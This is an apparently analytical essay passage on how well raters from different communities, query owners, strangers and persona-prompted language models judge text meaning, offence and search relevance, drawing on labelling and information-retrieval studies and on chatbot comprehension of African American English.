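For written text, equivalent expressions would mean giving both communities the same sentences. That would leave out "finna" and stressed "been", words that outsiders misread. A labelling project has to label the sentences people write, so it should follow Matsumoto's advice about balance but not about equivalence.

Li and colleagues' design is nearly balanced, because people from most groups served as in-group raters for some posts and out-group raters for others. The balance isn't exact, though. For example, no Black or Asian authors were over 43, so older Black and Asian raters could only be in the out-group. If some groups of raters were generally better at the task, the imbalance could explain part of a difference as small as 0.02.

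The 2020 sarcasm study contains a balanced comparison that Oprea and Magdy didn't analyse. British women and American men over 45 each read tweets by both groups of younger writers. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Readers over 45 | British women's tweets | American men's tweets |
|---|---|---|
| British women, text only | 0.548 | 0.404 |
| American men, text only | 0.526 | 0.523 |
| British women, with context | 0.540 | 0.498 |
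| American men, with context | 0.601 | 0.475 |

With only the text, readers who shared the writers' gender and country did better on both sets of tweets, by 0.07 on average. With context, those readers did worse on both, by 0.04 on average. There were 30 sarcastic tweets from each group of writers, so neither difference is strong evidence, but the reversal is a good reason not to rely on demographic matching to identify the writer's meaning.

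Demographic traits may also be the wrong traits to match raters on. In *Cultural in-group advantage*, African American, European American and international students judged American faces and voices. The study found an in-group advantage "sometimes by culture, less often by race". Race also poorly predicted which Philadelphia court reporters understood AAE. Matching raters on dialect or local knowledge might produce a larger advantage than Li and colleagues found, but their study recorded neither.

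### Asking the writer

A project that needs the intended meaning should ask the writer where it can. This may also cost less than paying outside raters. Li and colleagues paid writers $2.50 each, or about 42 cents for each of the 729 posts. At the rates they paid raters, six outside labels cost between $1.20 and $2.40 per post. These figures leave out platform fees and rejected submissions. A project can't ask the writers of old posts who have deleted their accounts, but a chatbot's requesters are present when they write and can say what they meant, much as searchers can judge their own results.

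Writers can also rephrase their own messages, as they did in the sarcasm studies, so that a project can compare the raters' paraphrases with the writers' own.

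## Do people judge answers to their own requests better than strangers do?

Search engineers faced this question long before chatbots existed. To find out whether a new version of a search engine is better, they need someone to judge which results are relevant to a query. They can rarely reach the person who typed it, so most projects pay strangers to work out what the searcher wanted. A few have also collected the searchers' own judgments, which can be used to estimate how much the strangers miss.

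### Gold, silver and bronze judges

Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, divided judges into three classes. Gold judges were task experts who had created the search topic, silver judges were experts who hadn't created it, and bronze judges were neither experts nor topic creators. The classes often disagreed about individual documents, and the choice of class had small but consistent effects on search systems' scores and rankings. Soboroff and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may be able to stand in for the others, with some caution, but that gold judges are preferable.

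Their gold judges knew both what they wanted and the subject they were asking about. People who ask a chatbot for help often know only what they want. The requester with the married aunt can tell whether a chatbot understood the question, but not whether it got the tax rules right. A tax adviser who doesn't speak AAE can check the rules but not whether the chatbot understood the question, so neither of them could judge the whole exchange alone.

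Gold judges also make mistakes. In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues invented the search topics and acted as gold judges, while two groups of bronze judges labelled the same web pages. The researchers then rechecked 218 pages that they had called irrelevant but that both bronze judges had called relevant, with at least one rating the page highly relevant. They changed their minds about 102 (46.8%), often noting that they didn't know how they had missed them.

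That figure covers only the most suspicious cases, so it doesn't show that gold judges are wrong half the time overall. The researchers also knew that two other people had found the pages relevant, and they had only about ten pages per topic to reread, compared with about 207 in the first round. They may not have needed answers to topics such as "PS5 price" and "chicken breast recipes", and someone with a real need might have read more carefully. Still, the result suggests a way to check labels with little extra work. A project can show requesters only the cases where strangers disagreed with them and ask whether they want to change their label.

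### Google's blind comparison

The most direct test is Chouldechova and Mease (2013), *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*. Over 19 weeks, they asked paid raters in the United States to contribute searches from their own Google histories that they had made for personal reasons. This produced 23,530 queries, each with a known "owner".

They then ran six experiments. Raters saw a query with two sets of ten results side by side and chose the set they would prefer if they had made the search, or said they had no preference. Each query went to its owner and to five other raters from the same pool. The screen didn't show whether a query was the rater's own, so raters could recognize their queries only from memory.

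In five of the experiments, Chouldechova and Mease built one set to be worse than the other by moving, replacing or removing results. They assumed that Google's own ordering is better on average than any rearrangement. A rater scored +1 for choosing the better set, 0 for no preference and −1 for choosing the worse set. The last three columns of the table show whether owners scored significantly higher, and how many raters of each kind a team would need to establish that the better set was better.

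| Better set | Worse set | Owners significantly higher? | Owners needed | Strangers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | 1st result, then 42nd to 50th | Yes | 19 | 24 |
| Top ten | Two high results swapped with two low ones | Yes | 191 | 322 |
| Top ten | 11th and 12th results moved up to 2nd and 3rd place | No | 60 | 60 |
| 1st result, then 12th to 20th | 21st result inserted in 5th place | No | 1,381 | 1,545 |
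| Top ten for a query of five or more words | Top ten after deleting the query's third word | Yes | 24 | 43 |

Owners scored higher than strangers on average in all five experiments, but only by 0.003 to 0.049. A gap of 0.049 would arise if, in about five of every 100 comparisons, owners picked the better set while strangers had no preference. So strangers did nearly as well as owners on most queries.

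Even a small difference between owners' and strangers' average scores can greatly reduce the number of raters needed. That number is roughly proportional to 1 / (average score)², because the uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters. If strangers averaged 0.10 and owners 0.14, a team would need only (0.10 / 0.14)², or 51%, as many owners as strangers. If the averages were 0.30 and 0.34, it would need 78% as many.

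In the experiments, using owners reduced the number of raters by between 0% and 44%. These percentages are rough because Chouldechova and Mease calculated them using one randomly chosen stranger per query, and each experiment kept only 39% to 55% of its queries after many raters failed to complete their tasks. With about that many queries, the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points for the 44% saving and roughly 50 for the 41% saving in the second experiment. The evidence that owners judge somewhat better is much stronger than the evidence for any particular saving.

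Memory could explain part of the owners' lead, but it doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Owners had already searched for the same thing on Google, so they might have recognised its usual top ten and preferred what looked familiar. But in the first experiment, neither set resembled the original page below the first result, and owners still did significantly better. In the third experiment, the better set was Google's usual top ten, but owners had almost no advantage.

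A more serious limitation is that the experiments defined "better" as agreement with Google. An owner who wanted something unusual, and correctly chose the set that counted as worse under Google's ordering, scored −1. Google had also long used strangers' ratings to evaluate its search results, so its ordering may have partly reflected strangers' tastes. Both problems would tend to hide an owner's advantage.

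The sixth experiment used a real change that Google was considering, so nobody knew in advance which set was better. Strangers disliked the change, while owners were roughly neutral, which matched the measured response of people in live searches. This suggests that owners represented real users better, but Chouldechova and Mease couldn't reveal the change or publish the live data, and they admit that the example isn't convincing without them.

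The queries were probably easier than usual for strangers to understand, because raters chose which searches to share and knew that other people would see them. Queries with spelling errors were about half as common as in a random sample of Google's American searches, perhaps because people who had mistyped a query and then corrected it shared the corrected version. If people tidy up their contributions in this way, a project that asks for volunteered requests may also get fewer with dialect spellings such as "finna", the requests outsiders are most likely to misread.

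The study measured the advantage of judging answers to one's own request, using owners and strangers from the same pool of American raters. It didn't test how raters from a different community would do, and Chouldechova and Mease didn't report whether strangers who resembled the owner did better than other strangers.

### Different judges, similar rankings

Other search research suggests that it hardly matters who judges. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) examined collections from TREC, a series of workshops where research groups test their search systems on shared topics and documents. Judges disagreed substantially about which documents were relevant, but their labels ranked the systems in almost the same order.

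Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated this work with newer systems. Eight search researchers relabelled results for 43 queries, two per query. Agreement with the original labels was low. On a four-level relevance scale, Fleiss' kappa was between 0.17 and 0.28 in the four groups of annotators. But the new and old labels produced similar rankings of systems, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.9.

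Kendall's tau compares two rankings by looking at every pair of systems:

tau = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders)

A tau of 0.9 therefore means that changing the judges reversed the order of about one pair in 20. A developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better would usually get the same answer from either set of judges.

Some judges are worse substitutes than others. Sakai and colleagues ranked 18 systems using their own gold labels and those of the two bronze groups. With a common measure of search quality, the two bronze rankings had taus of 0.74 and 0.49 with the gold ranking, so about 13% and 26% of system pairs changed order. The 95% intervals overlap (0.54 to 0.86 and 0.19 to 0.71) because there were only 18 systems. But the group with the lower tau also agreed less with the gold judges on individual pages. Sakai and colleagues suspect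 that training and motivation matter more than whether a judge created the topic.

Stable overall rankings can also hide problems with particular systems. Parry and colleagues found that systems based on large language models moved up or down more than most when the labels changed. Systems that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a simple keyword search fell significantly, possibly because developers had spent years improving their systems against the original labels and had partly fitted them to one set of judges' opinions.

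The annotators' notes show that they imagined different people typing the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder). One annotator imagined someone whose sibling had cerebral palsy and who wanted to know what to expect. Another imagined a reader with medical knowledge who wanted only the specific types, and rejected nearly every document. Their agreement with the original judge and each other was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.06. Both readings are reasonable, and nobody could check which was right because the queries came from Bing's logs and the people who typed them took no part in the study.

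This study also comes closest to showing an effect of community. In a pilot, annotators from outside the United States said they had trouble with American topics. For example, the query "dog day afternoon meaning" could be about an expression or the film *Dog Day Afternoon*. But Parry and colleagues didn't measure whether Americans judged such queries differently, and they could hardly have done so with eight annotators.

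### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Rankings are stable when judges' mistakes don't depend on which system they are judging. Two hypothetical chatbots, A and B, answer the same 1,000 requests, 900 in standard English and 100 in AAE. The requesters prefer A's reply to 468 of the standard English requests and B's to the other 432. A misreads all the AAE requests and B understands them, so the requesters prefer B's reply to all 100. B wins overall by 532 to 468.

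Now suppose strangers judge the replies instead, and each picks the wrong one 20% of the time, at random. With one stranger per request, chatbot B's expected lead shrinks to about 519 to 481, and the wrong chatbot wins about 6% of the time. Taking a majority vote of three strangers per request reduces that to less than 1%.

But suppose the strangers judge the standard English requests perfectly and misread the AAE requests the same way chatbot A does. They prefer A's replies to all 100 AAE requests, and A wins by 568 to 432. These strangers make mistakes on only 10% of the requests, half as many as the careless strangers, yet they choose the wrong chatbot every time. Adding more people from the same pool wouldn't correct this, and comparing two panels from that pool wouldn't reveal it, because both would rank the chatbots the same way.

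Carterette and Soboroff, in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, studied how large, systematic errors by some judges affect search engine evaluations. Average scores changed little, but the ranking of systems could change a lot.

Even the order in which judges see documents can produce a shared error. Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022), in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, collected eight labels for each of 32,375 pairs of a topic and a document. For four of the labels, judges first saw the documents that many search systems had ranked highly. For the other four, they saw documents in random order. Seeing the highly ranked documents first made judges favour them. Two panels' labels produced similar rankings of the search systems if both panels had used the same kind of order, but could produce quite different rankings otherwise. A team that always used one order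 would therefore see good agreement and have no reason to suspect a bias.

A developer whose raters don't speak some users' dialect therefore can't rely on the TREC result. It shows that rankings stay stable under the kinds of disagreement found among the TREC judges, but not necessarily when all the judges share a misreading.

### Searchers' own labels at Bing

Microsoft has used searchers' labels to check its raters. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) takes its ground truth from people who had just searched on Bing and marked results as good, neutral or bad. The team used these labels to build about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher preferred one result to the other. A labeller was correct on a pair if they gave the preferred result a higher score.

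| Labeller | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 times |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 times |
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

Thomas and colleagues published only these relative figures. If the figures are proportional gains, typical crowd workers matched the searcher's preference on at most 78% of pairs, because a 28% gain on 78% is already about 100%. Guessing would match 50%. The team didn't choose these pairs as a random sample of searches.

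Employees, mainly scientists and engineers who worked on measuring search quality, had the highest accuracy. Their expertise probably helped, but many of the searchers who supplied the ground truth were also Microsoft employees or contractors, so they may also have done well because they were judging their colleagues' searches. The study can't separate these explanations. Its data came from about 50 countries and ten languages, but it doesn't report accuracy by country, language or community, so it can't show whose searches the crowd workers or GPT-4 misjudged.

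GPT-4 also had help, because the team used searchers' labels to choose the prompt (the written instructions for the model) whose results matched those labels best. In a separate test on TREC documents, rewording one prompt without changing its meaning shifted the model's agreement with human judges between a kappa of 0.50 and 0.72, and nobody could have predicted from the wording which version would do best. Asking the model to imagine a panel of five different judges lowered kappa by 0.13 on average.

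The searchers' data also included descriptions of what they needed. Thomas and colleagues say that labels would be less accurate for ordinary queries without them. GPT-4's result is therefore partly evidence that a model can apply a stated need to a web page, which is easier than guessing the need from a few words. Sakai and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which experts' descriptions of a query's purpose also improved the labels of human judges without expertise. A project that can't ask requesters to judge every reply could ask each of them for one sentence about what they want and give it to the raters.

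GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its 28% lead is best read as an early result. Parry and colleagues tested later models on a related task, ranking documents by relevance. Measured against the original labels, the combined judgments of their human annotators scored 0.81 out of 1. The best model-based systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80, which the study could not meaningfully distinguish from the human score. But these scores measured agreement with labels from another stranger, not the searcher. A model that scored 0.95 might be better at predicting that stranger's opinions than at identifying what the searcher wanted, so Parry and colleagues warn against treating scores above the human level as progress.

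Microsoft's approach avoids this problem because it treats the searchers' own labels as correct. Microsoft can score strangers, employees and models against those labels, and use them to settle disagreements between strangers and a model. A company could do the same for each community it serves if enough people from each community label their own searches.

### Guessing a chatbot user's intent

Two datasets from 2026 record what people want from chatbots, but neither asked the people who wrote the requests.

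*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) introduced AIMS, a dataset for training systems that detect harmful requests. Six university students read 1,275 difficult prompts, described in one sentence what each user wanted, and marked each request as safe or harmful. They were told to infer intent from the prompt alone, without assuming motives the text didn't support. On prompts that more than one student labelled, agreement on the harm label had a kappa of 0.55. The descriptions of intent had an average similarity of 0.62 on a measure of sentence meaning that gives identical sentences a score of 1.

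Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) used language models for most of the labelling in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*. They built VagueBench, which tests whether chatbots ask questions when a request leaves something out. Models listed the goals and details in 4,930 detailed requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant, and the researchers then removed some of these to create vague versions. To check the models' lists, two graduate students made their own for 50 of the detailed requests. The students agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.87 and with the model at 0.83 and 0.81.

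These are good agreement figures, but they show that different readers found the same things in the same text, which reveals little about the user. Suppose two readers label requests for which yes and no are equally common, and each gives the obvious reading of the text 95% of the time and slips at random otherwise. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the requests, which is a kappa of 0.81.

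Their agreement with the users depends on how often the obvious reading is what the user meant:

| Share of requests where the obvious reading is right | Kappa between the readers | Kappa between a reader and the user |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0 |

Nothing in the readers' labels distinguishes the three rows. Only the users could say which one applies.

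Low agreement is more informative, because two raters who give opposite labels can't both be right. If the labels in AIMS were about evenly split between safe and harmful, a kappa of 0.55 means two students disagreed on about 22% of prompts. One student was wrong in each disagreement, so on average the students were right at most 89% of the time.

The similarity score of 0.62 has the same weakness and a second one. Ferrao and colleagues compare it with a score of 0.50 between the students' descriptions and a small language model's, and conclude that the model doesn't reliably recover the user's goal. But the students all followed the same guidelines and wrote short sentences of about 11 words, so some of their higher similarity may come from writing in the same style.

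Relying on the user's word would be risky in AIMS because the source dataset marks 70% of the selected prompts as adversarial. These prompts try to get round a chatbot's safety rules, for example by hiding a harmful request in a story, and someone doing this has good reason to lie about their intent. A company deciding whether to answer may also have to act on what the text supports, whatever the user privately wanted. Ferrao and colleagues found that training on the students' labels and descriptions improved the detection of harmful requests, but the labels aren't evidence that a system understands honest users who write in an unfamiliar way.

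Most requests in VagueBench are for ordinary advice or information, yet its "user" is a language model that holds the deleted details and reveals one when the chatbot asks about it. This setup shows whether a chatbot asks sensible questions, and most didn't. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question for fewer than 11% of the vague requests. After special training, one model did so roughly 90% of the time and rarely asked when a request was already complete.

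However, the simulated user has only other models' interpretation of the original request. If the labelling model misinterpreted "been married" in the original, the simulated user would wrongly confirm that the aunt is divorced, and a chatbot that correctly interpreted the phrase to mean she was married would lose marks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user is more cooperative than real people, and that the requests are all in English and from one platform.

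### Letting users score their own conversations

PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains about 8,000 conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and scored the replies they received. The method is still current, although the models are out of date. Each score comes from the person who knew what the request meant, and PRISM also records that person's background.

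Users' scores of their own conversations can't show how well strangers would have judged them unless strangers also score the same conversations, without seeing the users' scores. A user's overall score also combines whether the model understood the request with whether the reply was correct, well written or agreeable. Comparing groups of users is difficult too, because a lower average from one group may mean that the models served them worse or that they score more strictly.

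A chatbot company could adapt Google's experiment to fill the gap. Consenting users would state what they wanted before seeing any reply, so that a persuasive answer couldn't change their account of it. They would then choose between two replies without knowing which system wrote each. Strangers from the user's community and from other communities would make the same choice, seeing only the request and the two replies. Comparing users with strangers from their own community would show how much it helps to have made the request, and comparing the two groups of strangers would show how much it hurts to be an outsider.

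The users' choices would be the ground truth. This avoids the weakness in Google's design, which used a ranking that the company had already decided was better. Each user should also judge some pairs twice, because strangers can't be expected to match users more closely than users match themselves. Experts would need to check the facts separately, because the aunt's relative might choose the reply that wrongly says a married couple must file jointly, since it is clear, confident and about the right marriage.

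## Can raters predict how another group would judge?

A project that can't recruit enough people from every community could ask its existing raters to predict how the missing group would judge. Researchers call this vicarious rating. Each rater gives a personal judgment ("Does this comment offend you?") and a prediction ("Would it offend Republicans?"), and the researchers check the predictions against that group's own judgments. If outsiders predicted well, it would matter much less that a panel lacked members of the group.

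### Predicting offence across party lines

In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to rate 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. About 20 people rated each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. Each rater also predicted how the other two groups would react. The comments included a general sample of 1,110, another 600 containing the word "abortion" and 600 containing the word "gun".

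On personal offence in the general sample, the majority views of Democrats and Independents agreed most closely, but their kappa was only 0.43. The table shows how well each group's predictions matched the target group's own labels. The "own opinions" columns show how well the predictors' personal judgments matched those labels, which is the score they would have got by assuming the other group thinks as they do.

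| Predictors → target | General: predictions | General: own opinions | Abortion: predictions | Abortion: own opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans → Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Independents → Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Democrats → Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Independents → Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Democrats → Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
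| Republicans → Independents | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

On general comments, predicting another group's judgment was hardly better than assuming that group would agree. The differences in kappa run from −0.04 to +0.04, and each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.05 with 1,110 comments. In one case, a commenter wanted Trump and everyone associated with the insurrection in prison. Republicans found this offensive and predicted that Independents would too, but Independents didn't.

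Weerasooriya and colleagues call Republicans the worst predictors because they were less accurate than the other outside group for both groups they predicted. But Republicans' own opinions were also further from those groups' opinions. When Republicans predicted Democrats' reactions, their predictions improved on their own opinions as much as any group's did.

On abortion, all six sets of predictions matched the other group's judgments less well than the predictors' own opinions did. The gap was clearest when Independents and Republicans predicted each other, where assuming agreement would have worked about twice as well. The rows involving Democrats are harder to trust. Every comparison between a judgment or prediction by Democrats and one by another group gave a kappa near zero, so those labels may be poor. The labels for the gun comments look even less reliable, since all 12 corresponding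 kappas lie between −0.04 and 0.04. Politics alone could produce this only if agreement and disagreement cancelled out almost exactly for every pair of groups. Careless answers or nearly identical labels could also explain it.

Outsiders often agreed with each other about a group they misjudged. On general comments, Democrats' and Independents' predictions about Republicans agreed with each other at 0.49, the highest figure for any pair, but matched Republicans' own labels at only 0.37 and 0.35. A panel of Democrats and Independents would therefore look consistent about Republicans but often be wrong. On abortion, Republicans' and Independents' predictions of what offends Democrats agreed at 0.57, but neither group's predictions matched Democrats' own labels at all. A shared stereotype could explain this pattern, but so could faulty labels from the Democrats.

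### Groups without a single view

A prediction can also fail because the target group is divided. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, reanalysed the same ratings person by person. The table shows their agreement scores, which are read like kappa, first between members of the target group and then between members and outsiders predicting for them.

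| Target group | Among its members | With Democrats' predictions | With Republicans' predictions | With Independents' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.176 | – | 0.140 | 0.183 |
| Republicans | 0.139 | 0.127 | – | 0.163 |
| Independents | 0.208 | 0.145 | 0.171 | – |

An Independent's prediction matched a typical Democrat's or Republican's judgment slightly better than another member of that party did. This says more about the parties than about the Independents, because members of the same party hardly agreed with each other. One comment insulted Democrats by suggesting that they would soon count abortions as Covid deaths. All the Independents who rated it labelled it offensive, but only about two thirds of the Democrats did. (The researchers picked this example, and each group had only a handful of raters.)

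Small groups of raters also make the target of prediction unreliable. If 65% of all Democrats would find a comment offensive, a majority of seven randomly chosen Democrats will say so only 80% of the time. Someone who always predicted the party's true majority view would be marked wrong on a fifth of such comments. For these comments, knowing that the group is divided may be more useful than knowing the majority view. *When the Majority is Wrong* suggests taking particular care with texts that divide the group they target.

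Pandita and colleagues conclude that Democrats were the weakest predictors, whereas Weerasooriya and colleagues, using the same dataset, named Republicans. The two analyses used different measures, and the results are sensitive to small changes in the data. When Pandita and colleagues removed 25 of the 726 raters for low quality, agreement between the majority of Democrats' predictions about Independents and the Independents' own majority rose from 0.27 to 0.35. They suggest that a project with little money might recruit a few extra Independents, who were the best predictors of both parties. But they warn that this could backfire with coded insults, which most people outside the targeted group don't notice.

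### Imagining another view and asking for it

To predict another group's judgments, raters have to know which comments the groups disagree about, not just how often they disagree. Suppose two groups give the same yes-or-no label to 80% of comments. A rater who assumes that the other group always agrees is right 80% of the time. A rater who knows the true rate of disagreement and reverses 20% of their own answers at random is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68% of the time. If the rater overestimates the disagreement and reverses 40%, accuracy falls to 56%. Independents and Republicans may have overestimated their disagreement in this way when they predicted each other's reactions to the abortion comments.

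Psychologists have found a similar problem between individuals. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether putting yourself in someone else's shoes helps you judge what they think or feel. It did not consistently improve accuracy, and if anything slightly reduced it, though 68% of people in a survey expected it to help. People relied less on their own views, but what they used instead was no more accurate.

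In the last experiment, one partner in each of 104 couples predicted, on a seven-point scale, how much the other would agree with 20 opinion statements. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person, and others spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought were exactly right |
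|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined being their partner | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

People who imagined being their partner were also further off on average than those who used any strategy (1.71 points compared with 1.46). Asking helped only with the statements the couple had discussed, because the researchers had chosen statements unrelated to each other.

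These couples had been together for ten years on average, so they knew far more about each other than most raters know about another community. But a group's average may be easier to predict than one person's answer. In *Be Mindwise*, Epley warns that when groups are already in conflict, imagining the other side's view can polarise people further.

### Estimating a group's average

People and language models do better when they estimate a percentage. Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, asked at least 50 women and at least 50 men whether they found each of 120 comments toxic, and asked other people to estimate what percentage of women or men would say yes. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, added non-binary participants and gave language models the same estimation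 task.

People tended to underestimate how many members of a group would call a comment toxic. Their errors were larger for the other gender than for their own, especially when women predicted men's answers. The GPT models' estimates were more accurate than a single person's, even when that person belonged to the group. For women's judgments, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

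That is a fairly low standard. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, the share among n randomly chosen women has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n). This is 28 percentage points for three women and 22 for five. A model with errors of that size could replace a very small panel, but it would be a poor substitute for 50 women, whose standard error is 7 points.

The models did worse at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. When Amin and colleagues tested this, people significantly outperformed most models. This ability matters more when a group is missing from the panel, and a model can estimate average toxicity well without it.

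The model that Amin and colleagues tested on chatbot safety ratings also made larger errors for narrower groups, such as Black women with degrees, and for less common groups. The researchers attribute this to sparse or stereotyped training data. Some of the error may be noise in the human average, because fewer people from narrower groups rated each conversation.

### Models told to answer as a group member

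Developers can instead tell a model to answer as, for example, a Black woman in her thirties, hoping its answers will resemble those of real people in that group. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reviews prompts from 47 papers and finds that they differ in how they assign the role and which words signal the person's background. These differences make the studies' results hard to compare.

Early results were mixed. According to *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026), Beck and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding even one demographic trait to a prompt changed models' labels, and adding every trait had the largest effect. A 2025 study by Sun and colleagues found that such prompts rarely brought models closer to human raters.

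Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested every combination of traits on five small open models and five tasks. Agreement with human raters was usually highest with no more than three traits, and on several tasks most models did best with none. The best prompt for toxicity raised one model's kappa from 0.28 to 0.32, while adding race on a politeness task lowered another's from 0.35 to 0.25. Part of the apparent advantage of short profiles may come from selecting the best-scoring prompts. The toxicity data recorded eight traits, which allow 56 three-trait prompts but only one with all eight. The best of 56 prompts will tend to score higher than a single prompt, even if extra traits do no harm.

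Averages over all raters can hide who gains and who loses. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 open models with real raters from each group. When given no profile, the models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, best matched white raters and college graduates. The next table compares how much a profile changed these models' average rating (on a scale from 0 to 1) with how much the real group differed from all raters.

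| Group and task | Real group's difference | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White raters, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models' ratings exaggerated a difference for Black raters, showed one for women that was absent from the human ratings, and reversed one for Asian raters. On offensiveness, telling the models to answer as a Black person made their answers less like Black raters' own, by 0.074 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Exaggeration alone probably can't explain this. A model that started at the average human rating and moved up by 0.080 would overshoot Black raters' ratings by 0.028, which is still closer than the 0.052 gap it started with. More likely, the models' ratings were already too high and the profile raised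 them further. This fits the finding that the more a profile raised offensiveness ratings, the further the answers moved from the group's own.

The human differences in the table are uncertain. The offensiveness ratings come from POPQUORN, which Maurer and colleagues showed has too few raters from each group to measure racial gaps precisely. Occhipinti and colleagues' error margins cover variation between models but not between the people who took part. Much stronger models now exist, but in this study larger models gained no more from a profile than smaller ones, although they matched human raters better overall.

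Wang and colleagues, whose results for whole pools of raters were more encouraging, found only a small gain for particular groups. The correlation between models' predictions and a group's average judgment rose from 0.27 to 0.30 when the models were given demographic information and told to reason about how the person's background might matter. But Amin and colleagues found that turning on a model's reasoning mode often made its estimates worse, because the model began applying a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people would say.

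### Predicting a reaction and recovering a request

Even a perfect prediction of a group's judgment may not be enough to interpret a request correctly, because the ground truth is what one person meant, whereas for offence it is the group's own reaction. If 80% of AAE speakers would take "I'm finna pull up on you" as friendly, a rater who predicts that majority view will still be wrong about the writers who meant a confrontation.

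The message about the married aunt is easier, because AAE speakers have a shared rule for stressed "been". A rater who can predict how they would read the message will usually get its meaning. But a rater needs to know the rule to make that prediction, and anyone who knows the rule can read the message directly, without imagining life as an AAE speaker.

Asking people directly could work better for dialect than it did for the couples. The couples' statements were unrelated to each other, but messages share words and grammar, so one explanation of "finna" helps with every message that contains it. A project could ask speakers about recurring expressions and give their answers to all its raters. A developer could also ask a model what stressed "been" means in AAE, instead of telling it to answer as a Black user. This would test whether the model can interpret the dialect without bringing in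 its other associations with Black people.

A project that still wants to use predictions shouldn't rely on raters to say when they are guessing, because the people who imagined being their partner were about as confident as those who had asked their partner. The project should collect some labels from the group itself, or from the requesters if the question is what they meant, and check whether the predictions match those labels better than the raters' own opinions do.

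## How can a model's understanding be compared across groups when the raters differ too?

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot understands AAE speakers as well as it understands other users. Outsiders may misread AAE, so the company asks each community to rate the replies to its own members. Because the two sets of scores then come from different people, a lower average for one group may only reflect stricter scoring, as with PRISM's users.

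### Ten varieties of English

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues used this design for standard American English, standard British English and eight other varieties: AAE and Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English. They sent informal messages in each variety to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Native speakers then scored 879 of the replies from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. For comprehension, they rated how far the reply indicated "that the input was fully understood".

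GPT-3.5's replies to the eight non-standard varieties scored 9% worse on comprehension than its replies to the two standard ones. Raters also found the replies to non-standard varieties 15% more condescending, 19% more stereotyping and 25% more demeaning, but 10% more respectful. Fleisig and colleagues call the result for respect counterintuitive and suggest that raters may find standard English more respectful.

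Alternatively, raters for the eight varieties may have tended to choose higher numbers whatever the question. That would raise the scores for both respect and the three faults, and hide part of the comprehension gap. For example, if these raters scored everything 10% higher, comprehension would really be 17% worse, since 0.91 / 1.10 is about 0.83. If they were stricter than the others only about comprehension, the real gap could be zero. We can't tell from the study which of these is true, because each rater scored replies to only one variety.

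Chance differences between individual raters are a less likely explanation for the gap. If replies to the standard varieties averaged 4.5, a 9% drop would be about 0.4 points. With about 14 raters per variety, there were roughly 28 for the standard varieties and 114 for the rest. Even if individual raters' baselines had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between the two groups' average baselines would have a standard error of only about 0.1 points. But a rating habit shared by most raters of a variety could produce the whole gap.

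The messages differed too. The American and British ones were Reddit posts, the Singaporean ones were text messages, and the Jamaican ones, like those in several other varieties, were personal letters. In a sample from the Jamaican survey, ChatGPT answers as the letter's recipient and assures the writer that Mama and eight other named people are doing well. A rater might find that strange even if the model understood every word of the letter.

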